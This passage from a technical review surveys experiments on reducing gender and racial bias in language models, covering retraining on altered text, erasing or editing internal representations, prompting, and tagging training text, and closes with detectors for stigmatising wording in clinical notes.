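| GPT-2, none | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, swapped text | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-2, swapped and rewritten text | 56.1% | 75.3% |

For BERT, plain swapping reduced bias by only 1.4 points while reducing language ability by 11.5 points. Rewriting recovered most of the lost ability. The table does not include a model trained on the same commentary without swaps, so some of each change may come from the extra training itself.

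### Reweighting the toy corpus

Reweighting gives each sentence its own weight in the training loss. To remove the association between two words $x$ and $y$, the weight is the frequency we would expect if they were independent, divided by the frequency we observe:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{P(x)\,P(y)}{P(x,y)}$$

In the toy corpus, the expected frequency of "nurse" with each pronoun is 0.10, and the observed frequencies are 0.18 for "she" and 0.02 for "he".

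$$w(\text{nurse},\text{she}) = \frac{0.10}{0.18} \approx 0.56 \qquad w(\text{nurse},\text{he}) = \frac{0.10}{0.02} = 5$$

The 180 sentences with "she" now have a total weight of 100, and so do the 20 with "he". The PMI between "nurse" and each pronoun is zero, and a model that minimised the weighted loss would give each pronoun a probability of 0.5 after "nurse" if it had no other information.

The cost is that half of what the model learns about nurses comes from 20 sentences. A standard formula for the effective sample size measures this:

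$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{200^2}{180 \times 0.56^2 + 20 \times 5^2} \approx 72$$

The 200 weighted sentences are about as informative as 72 sentences with equal weights. Weighting also magnifies any quirk in the 20 sentences with "he". Twelve of them mention the army, so army sentences rise from 8% to 31% of the text about nurses after weighting. If "he" in one of the 20 refers to the nurse's patient, that mistake counts nine times as much as one in a sentence with "she".

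Balancing one pair of words also leaves longer phrasings unbalanced. This table applies the weights to the contexts from the theory section:

| Other words in the sentence | Weighted "she" | Weighted "he" | Share with "she" before | Share with "she" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "army" | 2 | 60 | 25% | 4% |
| "night shift" | 3 | 25 | 50% | 10% |
| neither | 95 | 15 | 98% | 86% |
| all sentences | 100 | 100 | 90% | 50% |

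These weights balance the text overall, but not within any of the three contexts. A model trained with them would still predict "she" in most sentences about nurses. It would also associate night-shift nurses with men, an association that was absent from the original text.

A developer could calculate separate weights for each context, but the weights soon become extreme. Among the sentences that mention neither the army nor a night shift, each of the three with "he" would need a weight of 29 to balance the context. If a context had no sentences with "he", no weight could balance it. Real text also has far more contexts than any developer could list.

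Weights can also adjust during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare kinds of sentence have little influence. Distributionally robust optimisation instead looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise the loss on whichever group of sentences $g$ the model predicts worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\text{loss}(\theta)\right]$$

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, used a version of this method to train BERT and similar models further. They report that it significantly reduced bias with little loss of performance, and that it needs no lists of gendered or religious words. But it gives more weight to any sentence that is hard to predict, including sentences that are unusual but don't contradict a stereotype.

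### Removing whole sources

Developers can also choose which sources to train on. Dodge and colleagues suggested this after finding that words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive more often than words near "Arab", by 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles, and its Al Jazeera articles showed no gap.

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with 1 billion parameters, that were trained with the same settings on different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit from the Dolma corpus brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Removing FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised its score for stereotypes about physical appearance. Each removal from Dolma raised both that score and the StereoSet score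 for religion.

Mixing corpora and filtering them for quality didn't have consistent effects either. Models trained only on Dolma preferred the stereotype in 61.0% of StereoSet pairs, and those trained only on another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, did so in 61.9%. Models trained on a mixture of the two with three-quarters DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%, higher than with either corpus alone. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as rated by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

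Some of these changes are probably noise, because the comparison used one model per mixture and scores on physical appearance can differ widely even between models trained on identical text. Overall scores vary much less, so the larger overall changes are more likely to be real. But a developer can't easily predict the result of removing a source, because it deletes thousands of pairings at once, including some that counter a stereotype.

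### Adding stereotyped sentences

If word pairings in training text cause a model's associations, adding stereotyped pairings should strengthen its bias. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, had GPT-4o write 1,000 stereotyped sentences and mixed them into about 1.5 million sentences from Wikipedia. The added sentences made up at most 0.07% of the text. They then trained small models from scratch and measured how often each model scored the more stereotyped sentence in a CrowS-Pairs pair as more likely.

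In n-gram models, which predict words directly from counts of short sequences, the score rose by no more than about one percentage point. Small transformers changed much more, but somewhat larger ones did not:

| Stereotyped sentences added | Small transformers | Larger transformers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| about 330 | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 49.1% |

The larger models' scores varied by about three points between versions, so their slight fall is weak evidence of a real change. Kabir and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to biased data. That may not apply to the models people use, because the larger models in this study had only 12 to 14 million parameters, about 1% as many as the smaller OLMo 2.

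The scores also depended on things other than the added stereotypes. In one type of small transformer, using Wikipedia text from 2020 instead of 2018 raised the average score from 34% to 47% without any added sentences, a bigger change than adding all 1,000 stereotypes produced on average. When the researchers mixed the 1,000 stereotyped sentences with only 1,000 neutral ones, the score stayed low even though half the text was stereotyped. They conclude that a model has to learn a fair amount of language before it can pick up a bias.

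### When a bias survives further training

The most serious challenge to changing the text comes from Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested whether reducing bias in a pretrained model leads to fairer results after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of one task). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and, separately, to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

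Weakening RoBERTa's gender associations before fine-tuning barely changed the gender gaps in the finished classifier. However much the researchers weakened the associations, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". A version of RoBERTa with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.93.

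The fine-tuning text predicted the gaps better. When 10% more of an occupation's biographies used "she", the classifier's success rate for women, relative to men, was 6.5% higher. But the gaps stayed almost the same when the researchers removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. As in the toy corpus, balancing the totals didn't change the sentences in which the words appeared.

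They also deleted every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning comments. The table shows how closely the resulting classifier's pattern of false alarms across identity terms matched the ordinary classifier's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | All comments kept as written | Identity terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

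The pattern disappeared only when the model had neither pretraining nor identity terms in its fine-tuning text. Either source alone was apparently enough to produce much of the bias. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect it learned this from insults on the web. Skipping pretraining lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 67%, so it isn't a practical solution.

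A high correlation means that the same terms remained the worst affected, but the number of false alarms could still fall. In the pretrained model, deleting 10% of the mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% lower rate of false alarms. Steed and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which an extra round of training to reduce bias helped in later tasks.

Their experiments weakened associations by editing a trained model, not by changing its pretraining text. Nadkarni and colleagues changed the pretraining text but didn't fine-tune the model for a decision afterwards. None of these studies measures how a change in pretraining text affects decisions about people.

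### Tests on newer models

Developers now often adapt a model with a written prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Sivakumar and colleagues found that a model's behaviour when prompted correlates closely with its original bias, so Steed and colleagues' result may not apply to prompted models. Changing the training text could therefore matter more if an employer prompts a model to rank résumés than if it fine-tunes one.

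Fine-tuning newer models on altered text has had discouraging results. Görge and colleagues removed stereotyped sentences from a collection of text, added gender-swapped ones and used the result to fine-tune three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models often did better on bias tests than the originals. But in several cases, fine-tuning on unaltered text of the same kind worked just as well or better. On the RedditBias test, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved more with unaltered text than with text from a simple gender-swapping program.

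Studies that compare a model retrained on altered data only with the original model can mistake the effect of extra training for the effect of better data. Görge and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so heavier training might have had a larger effect. It might also have harmed general language ability more, since even the light version lowered the larger Llama's score on a general language test by 6.4 points.

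In a simpler test, the models completed sentences about 20 occupations, half of them stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. After training on the carefully swapped text, the models used fewer masculine words for the male occupations, which brought them closer to balance, but they used too many feminine words for the female occupations. This is probably because the original text had about 2.5 times as many masculine terms as feminine ones, and the program was designed to balance those totals, not the pairings with each job. Adding more text about women made the models more likely to write about women in every job, including nursing.

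## Experiments on trained models: erasing or suppressing an association

Developers who can't afford to retrain a model can try to change the finished one while leaving the words themselves in use. They can alter the numbers it uses to represent words, edit the settings it learned in training, or instruct it to avoid stereotypes in a prompt.

### Subtracting a gender direction

The oldest method treats gender as a direction in the space of word vectors. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. If the step from "he" to "she" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", their shared direction represents gender, and a program can measure how far any other word lies along it.

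Suppose each vector has only two numbers. "He" is (1, 1) and "she" is (4, 5), so the step between them is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by the length gives the gender direction $\vec{g}$ = (0.6, 0.8). If "nurse" is (5, 0), its dot product with $\vec{g}$ is 3, so it lies three units towards the female end. Erasure subtracts those three units:

$$\vec{w}' = \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g} = (5, 0) - 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$$

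Before the subtraction, the dot product of "nurse" was 20 with "she" and 5 with "he". Afterwards, it is 0.8 with both. If "hospital" is (4, −3), which has no gender component, its dot product with "nurse" is 20 both before and after. The subtraction removes only the lean of "nurse" towards "she", so the word is still usable.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so researchers look for the direction that best fits many pairs of words. They don't erase that direction from words such as "mother", whose meaning includes gender.

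### Why the words still cluster

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that subtracting a gender direction from word vectors leaves much of the bias in place. Words that had leaned female still had vectors similar to one another, and so did words that had leaned male. One likely reason is that words are also linked through shared neighbours, and no single direction captures all of those links.

In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) repeated the test at the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator. They took six public sets of word vectors and removed directions for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, one after another. For each characteristic, they selected the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly either way before the removal. They then trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of these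 words to predict each word's original lean from its nearest neighbours after the removal.

On the other 4,000 words, the classifier was right about gender 92% of the time in GloVe, a popular set of vectors. Its accuracy was above 77% for every characteristic in every set, compared with 50% for guessing. A résumé screener that used these vectors could therefore still learn to treat "female" words differently.

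The researchers also had each set complete 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to" what. They counted answers that reflected a stereotype and answers that made no sense:

| Vectors | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| Spacy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |
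| SBERT | 4 | 29 | 4 | 35 |
| BERT | 16 | 41 | 53 | 87 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 27 | 88 | 90 |

Biased answers increased in all six sets, partly because the altered vectors kept producing the same answer. Spacy's vectors produced "unemployed" for ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor people, and GPT-2's produced "uncle" for every analogy about men and women.

This is a harsh test of the method. Removing six directions in a row probably does more damage than removing one, and BERT and GPT-2 aren't designed to represent words out of context. Some of the directions were also poorly defined. The ethnicity direction came from pairs such as "migrant" and "citizen", while the analogies compared "white" with "black". For gender, where the pairs were clearer, the number of biased answers barely changed, from 15 to 14.

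The result also depends on the test used. On the 2017 word-vector test, which compares average similarities, the same removal eliminated most of the stereotypes that Dwyer and colleagues had detected. A firm that ran only that test would have concluded that the method worked.

### Keeping "waitress" female

Newer methods apply the same geometry inside language models, where a series of layers updates a list of numbers for every token. LEACE, a method from 2023, changes these numbers as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept from them. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of classifier, such as the nearest-neighbour one in the Financial Conduct Authority's pilot.

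Erasing everything about gender would go too far, because a waitress is a woman by definition and a nurse is not. Holsteg and colleagues designed a method called SPLICE to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the stereotype varies along the arrow (1, 0) and the fact along the arrow (1, 1). The arrows aren't at right angles, so erasing one affects the other. The smallest change that removes the stereotype turns the fact arrow into (0, 1). SPLICE instead slides every point parallel to the stereotype arrow until it reaches the line of the fact arrow, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(y, y)$. The stereotype arrow shrinks to (0, 0), while the fact arrow is still (1, 1). (Both methods also rescale the numbers first, which this example leaves out.)

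The researchers tested the methods on three Llama models with openings such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it with men and another for how male it is as a matter of fact. They then fitted a regression to the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she":

$$\log \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = \alpha + \beta_s \cdot \text{stereotype} + \beta_f \cdot \text{fact}$$

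The table gives $e^{\beta}$, the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a score rises by one. A factor of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Method | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
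| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the effect of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model, but still changed it. The factual effect grew by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. On WinoBias, the pronoun test from the retraining experiments, SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE did in two of the three models.

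SPLICE has an advantage only in some uses. Holsteg and colleagues prove that both methods lead to identical predictions if a developer trains a new linear classifier on the altered numbers without the usual penalty on large weights. The choice of method matters mainly when the model's last layer stays fixed, as it does when a model writes text. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. A person has to supply the scores SPLICE uses, so a developer who recorded nurses as female by definition would preserve the stereotype.

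### Switching off single neurons

A direction can involve every number in a layer. If a stereotype depended on only a few of those numbers, often called neurons, a developer could set them to zero and leave the rest alone. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked in GPT-2 Small for neurons that were much more active for a StereoSet stereotype than for its opposite or an unrelated word. Some were over 700,000 times as active, although a ratio that large may only mean that the activity it was compared with was close to zero.

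D'Souza then switched off 300 of the most extreme features one at a time. On average, this made the stereotyped completion only 0.01% to 0.03% less likely. The largest reduction was 0.71% according to the thesis's results table, or 2.38% according to its text, and either would be small. The stereotyped completion became more likely in 41% to 51% of cases, depending on the part of the model.

Switching off whole groups of neurons had little more effect. D'Souza trained a classifier that recognised stereotyped sentences from the model's internal numbers with 73% accuracy. Removing about 5% of the neurons reduced the classifier to guessing. But when D'Souza switched off 400 high-impact neurons in the model, the share of StereoSet pairs in which it rated the stereotype as more likely fell only from 56.0% to 55.9%. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, a similar change lowered the share from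 58.2% to 57.7%. Language ability hardly changed in either model.

This is probably because the model stores the same information in many places. A classifier could detect stereotypes with 73% accuracy from GPT-2's word vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, so later layers can recover information that an earlier one has lost. The neurons that a classifier relies on are therefore not necessarily the ones the model needs.

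### Editing the model's weights

A developer can also change the weights, the settings a model learns in training. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, trained small "editor" networks to calculate weight changes in a few of a model's layers. The editors were trained on sets of three sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "soft" replaced by "determined" or "fish". The goal was to make the "soft" and "determined" sentences equally probable without changing the probability of the meaningless "fish" sentence.

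The table shows the results for gender in Llama 3 8B, along with those of three earlier methods. SentenceDebias and INLP erase linear directions, and Self-Debias uses prompts.

| Method | Stereotype preferred | Meaningful word preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 95.8% |
| SentenceDebias | 68.6% | 95.6% |
| INLP | 68.2% | 94.4% |
| Self-Debias | 65.5% | 55.8% |
| BiasEdit | 49.2% | 82.4% |

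Linear erasure kept the model's language ability but removed little of the bias. BiasEdit brought the stereotype score to almost exactly 50%, but the edited model gave a meaningless word the higher probability about 18% of the time, up from 4%. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. The paper's claim of "little to no impact" on general ability fits the smaller Gemma and GPT-2 models better, whose scores on general tests barely changed.

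The training target is also questionable. Training taught the editors to preserve the model's behavior on meaningless sentences, but not on true statements about groups. Making "soft" and "determined" equally probable also does not account for how common each word is.

### Swapping internal states before and after post-training

Editing works better if developers know which parts of a model produce a bias and whether post-training has already changed them. Yahia and colleagues studied this with activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another. They used StereoSet sentences on gender, race and profession, and measured how strongly a model prefers the stereotyped version.

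The procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference for "lazy" over "diligent". In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the internal numbers at one point from the clean run. The share of the preference that returns shows how much that point contributes:

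$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.08 in the patched run, patching restores 0.06 of the 0.08 lost to corruption, or 75%.

The researchers then restored numbers from the post-trained version of a model in the version without post-training, and the reverse. In three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, these swaps recovered about as much of the preference as the model's own numbers did, and at the same points. Post-training had changed the strength of some preferences. For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. But the preference was still strongest for gender, followed by profession and then race.

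Yahia and colleagues' evidence does not establish that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, as they suggest. They studied ordinary post-training, which may include little that targets these stereotypes, and BiasEdit shows that a targeted change to an already trained model can shift the same kind of score substantially. They also measured sentence probabilities, which may stay the same even when a model's answers to users change.

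Post-training seems to change how models treat job applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) studied 29 models, which overall favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. It found that post-training had shifted the models' internal representations of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and those of gender and race towards higher odds.

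### When a model doesn't recognise race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case where a model seems to be less fair without information about groups, although erasing such information is meant to make models fairer. They asked two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with post-training and one without, to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". They also asked the models directly whether they agreed with such pairings.

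| Test | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotypes but made the biased pairings more common. In these word lists, "black" and "white" can refer to races or colours. Adding the word "color" to the prompt hardly changed the post-trained model's score, but using names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead of "black" and "white" lowered it to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%.

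Sun and colleagues studied how a smaller Llama 3 interpreted "black" and "white" by copying its internal numbers for these words into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, numbers taken from word lists pushed the answer towards colour, while numbers taken from racial names pushed it towards race. The version without post-training leaned only slightly towards race in both cases. They propose that safety training takes effect only once a model has recognised that a question is about race.

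Researchers reduced biased pairings by strengthening the model's representation of race. They replaced the internal numbers for "black" and "white" with numbers from the phrase "Race: black and white", which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. This worked best in the early layers. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as races reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. When they restricted this training to the early layers, agreement with explicit stereotypes fell too, from 61.1% to 11.5%.

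Restricting the training to the early layers also limited the damage to the model's usefulness. The original model failed to give an answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% after training the early layers and 16.8% after training all layers.

If the explanation is right, erasing race from a model could disable the mechanism that suppresses stereotypes. The explanation might also account for why models judge dialect speakers harshly but praise African Americans when the group is named, although this study didn't test dialect.

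The evidence has two weaknesses. First, a model that pairs the colour black with guilt may be repeating old figures of speech, but Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. Second, the training examples identified the words as races, but one also described unequal treatment of Black and White employees, so the model may have learned to be cautious about discrimination as well as to recognise race. Replacing the internal numbers is a cleaner test, and it had a smaller effect.

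### Prompts compared with further training

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four ways of prompting a model with four ways of changing its weights. They used short questions that lack the information needed for an answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user in the same office is productive, and conversations of five turns. The score is the percentage of responses that don't express the stereotype. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the change in its BoolQ accuracy where the researchers measured it:

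| Method | Short questions | Conversations | BoolQ change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 76.8 | |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 52.6 | 89.2 | |
| Prompt: revise the first answer | 82.7 | 83.0 | |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 95.5 | 78.8 | |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 82.8 | 94.4 | |
| Training on counter-stereotyped answers | 52.1 | 82.1 | −0.03 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 58.6 | 82.5 | +0.3 |
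| Training for helpfulness and harmlessness | 46.1 | 88.7 | −2.0 |
| Subtracting a "bias vector" from the weights | 82.8 | 80.6 | −22.6 |

To get the bias vector, the researchers trained a copy of the model to give biased answers and recorded how its weights changed. Subtracting that change from the original model improved its bias score on short questions but badly damaged its general ability. The same happened in three other models. The other three kinds of training kept general ability almost intact in all four models but did less to reduce bias on the short questions.

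On average, prompting did better than training in every model where the researchers tried both. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually gave the best results, which is consistent with its effect on word-association scores in some models. Larger models benefited more from prompts. Rewriting the question worked well for short questions but poorly in long conversations, where the rewrite sometimes changed the meaning.

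Some of these scores are hard to interpret because a counter-stereotyped answer counts as unbiased. A model that always called the wheelchair user productive and the jogger unproductive would score 100. A model that chose at random would score about 50, so Llama's original score of 52.4 isn't evidence that it favours stereotypes. The comparison may also understate how well training works, because three of the four training methods used StereoSet sentences, which look quite different from the test questions.

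### Erasure and prompts in decisions about applicants

The best answer to the short questions is that nobody can tell, but an employer can't respond to an application that way. A lower association score may not help either, since Steed and colleagues found that weakening RoBERTa's gender associations barely changed a classifier they later built from it.

Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested how prompts and erasure affect models' decisions in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had two small models answer yes or no to invented university and job applications, each with a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more White applicants than Black ones, and Llama 3.2 3B hired 60% more Asian applicants than White ones.

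The researchers measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications with names from four racial groups and calculating the standard deviation of its decisions, multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if all four get the same decision and 50 if only two get in. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score for university admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.1.

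Some prompts brought the bias score to zero only because the model gave everyone the same decision. Gemma rejected everyone when the prompt disavowed affirmative action, and Llama accepted everyone under several fairness prompts. Anyone who looked only at the bias score would have considered these prompts completely successful.

Prompts may have done better in BiasFreeBench because its models were larger, or because its best prompts had the model reason or revise before answering, whereas Nguyen and Tan required an immediate yes or no answer.

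Erasure was more successful. The researchers searched for the part of a model's internal numbers that, when copied from one applicant to another, changed the decision as if the name had changed. They replaced that part with its average across applicants of all races, so it no longer differed between applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, and Llama's bias in admissions by 32%. The operation isn't very precise, since the part that worked best in Gemma took up 500 of its 2,048 dimensions.

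This result appears to conflict with *Aligned but Blind*, but the models had different faults. In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, the models inferred race from names and this affected their decisions, so averaging out race helped. On Sun and colleagues' word lists, the model seemed not to detect race at all. A developer would have to find out which fault a model has before deciding whether to erase or strengthen its representation of race, and the fault could differ between tasks.

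An erasure that works with one prompt may not work with another. Erasing the part of Gemma that represented race in admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but the method could fail when the researchers changed the format of the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race explicitly. The method transferred even less well in Llama. An employer that reworded its screening prompt would therefore need to test the model for bias again.

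## Flagging experiments: marking phrases and leaving them in place

Flagging a phrase leaves the wording unchanged. A developer can add flags to training documents, to text that someone is writing, or to a model's input or output.

### What a model learns from a tag

To flag training text, developers add a tag, an extra token next to the passage it describes. The model then learns one set of probabilities for marked text and another for unmarked text. It can still learn facts from the marked passages. When people use the finished model, the developer supplies the tag for unmarked text so that the model writes that kind of text.

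Suppose a detector marks stereotyped sentences in the toy corpus, where 180 of the 200 sentences about nurses have "she". It marks 80 that call nursing women's work, all of them with "she". The other 120 have "she" 100 times and "he" 20 times. A model that matched these frequencies would write "she" 83% of the time in unmarked text, compared with 90% if no sentences were marked. Most of the association remains because it comes from ordinary sentences such as "The nurse said that she was tired", which no detector should mark.

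A tag can also record the gendered words themselves. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) did this with a chatbot trained on conversations between characters in a fantasy game. In those conversations, 73% of the gendered words (such as "king" or "she") were masculine. Without tags, the chatbot exaggerated the imbalance. Even where the only gendered words in the original reply were feminine, the chatbot used masculine ones nearly 78% of the time, and one of its replies was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom".

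The researchers then tagged each reply according to whether it contained masculine words, feminine words, both or neither. They also added gender-swapped copies and newly written conversations. Choosing a different tag greatly changed how many gendered words the chatbot used. When the chatbot was given the "neither" tag, human judges had more trouble guessing the speaker's gender but found the conversations just as engaging. The test covers only gendered words, so a chatbot can avoid words like "she" and still give female characters stereotyped roles. The word list used for tagging also missed "hag" and "wench", which are common in the game. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) assigned tags with a trained classifier instead, because word lists cover too little.

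### Tags in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a toxicity classifier to score every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of pretraining text, and put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence. When they prompted the model with the "good" tag, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Tagging throughout pretraining also worked better than adding tags only later in training.

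The same classifier assigned the tags and scored the output, so its mistakes would not show up in the results. If it wrongly rated a dialect as toxic, as older toxicity classifiers did, a model that learned to avoid the dialect would get a better score. Korbak and colleagues also tested for personal information and badly formatted code, but not for social bias.

More recent experiments give some reason to mark harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often people could get a model to comply with harmful requests after further training on maths problems. Pretraining only on the documents rated safest raised this rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. The rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning, though other changes to the pretraining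 text may account for part of that gap.

A tag can also be a judgement that the model learns to write. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after about every hundred words of training text. The finished model wrote these verdicts on its own output and stopped if the verdict was "unsafe". It flagged 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model trained on verdicts only in post-training. Its "unsafe" verdicts were correct slightly less often, at 95%, down from 98%.

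*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) went further and added short first-person notes to about a tenth of the training documents. Each note commented on the preceding passage in light of a written set of values. Models trained on the notes throughout pretraining made better choices in moral dilemmas than models trained on them only near the end, provided that the post-training answers were in the same style as the notes. In principle, such a note could be added after a performance review to explain that reviewers often use "aggressive" differently for men and women.

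These three newer studies are good evidence that a model can learn from marked text without imitating it, but none reports a test of social bias among its main results. A detector can often recognise a harmful request from one passage, whereas the link between nurses and "she" is spread over thousands of harmless passages.

Tags can also have side effects. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) put information about each document before its text. Models trained this way were worse than other models at inferring the type of text from a short prompt, but did as well when the prompt was long. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used web addresses as tags and left them out near the end of training so that the model would also work without them.

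Applying the same idea during fine-tuning takes fewer resources. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) took fine-tuning examples that displayed an unwanted trait and added a single instruction naming the trait. The trained model showed less of the trait when the instruction was absent, perhaps because it had learned to link the trait with the instruction.

### Detectors for clinical notes

A hospital could flag stigmatising wording as a doctor or nurse writes a note, before colleagues read it or a model summarises it. The detector that Sun and colleagues built for Chicago hospital notes needed thousands of hand-sorted sentences. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* explains that sorting sentences by hand is slow and expensive because it takes experienced clinicians, and tests language models that need only a few examples in the prompt.

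Rare kinds of wording are a particular problem. For *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, annotators read 1,771 notes from births and marked 963 passages. Only 51 of these questioned a patient's credibility. A search for similar sentences added 502 passages, and every detector improved. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, performed best.

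These studies measure how well software finds the wording, not whether clinicians accept its suggestions or patients then get better care. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes a planned system that would also help nurses change their wording, but the paper is a protocol and has no results yet.

### Four sentences that need context

Studies also define stigmatising language differently, according to the review *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*. Most look for words that convey judgement, but one of the review's examples contains no judgemental word. A clinician wrote that a patient said a wound had "busted open", and the quotation marks drew attention to how the patient talks.

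Suppose a word list contains "aggressive", "queer" and "alcoholic". The table compares it with a classifier that reads context correctly.

| Sentence | Why context matters | Word list | Context-reading classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient states that the wound "busted open". | Quotation | No flag | Flag |
| Our queer parents' group meets on Tuesdays. | Reclaimed word | Flag | No flag |
| The biopsy showed an aggressive tumour. | Medical term | Flag | No flag |
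| "I'm an alcoholic, six years sober," she told us. | Self-description | Flag | No flag |

The first sentence is the review's example, and the other three are invented. The list fails on all four, though it would work well on "The patient was aggressive and rude". Quotation is the hardest case because quotation marks can either mock a patient or accurately record an important statement. In the last sentence, the patient's own word belongs in the note, but if the doctor wrote "this alcoholic" in the next line, that phrase should be flagged.

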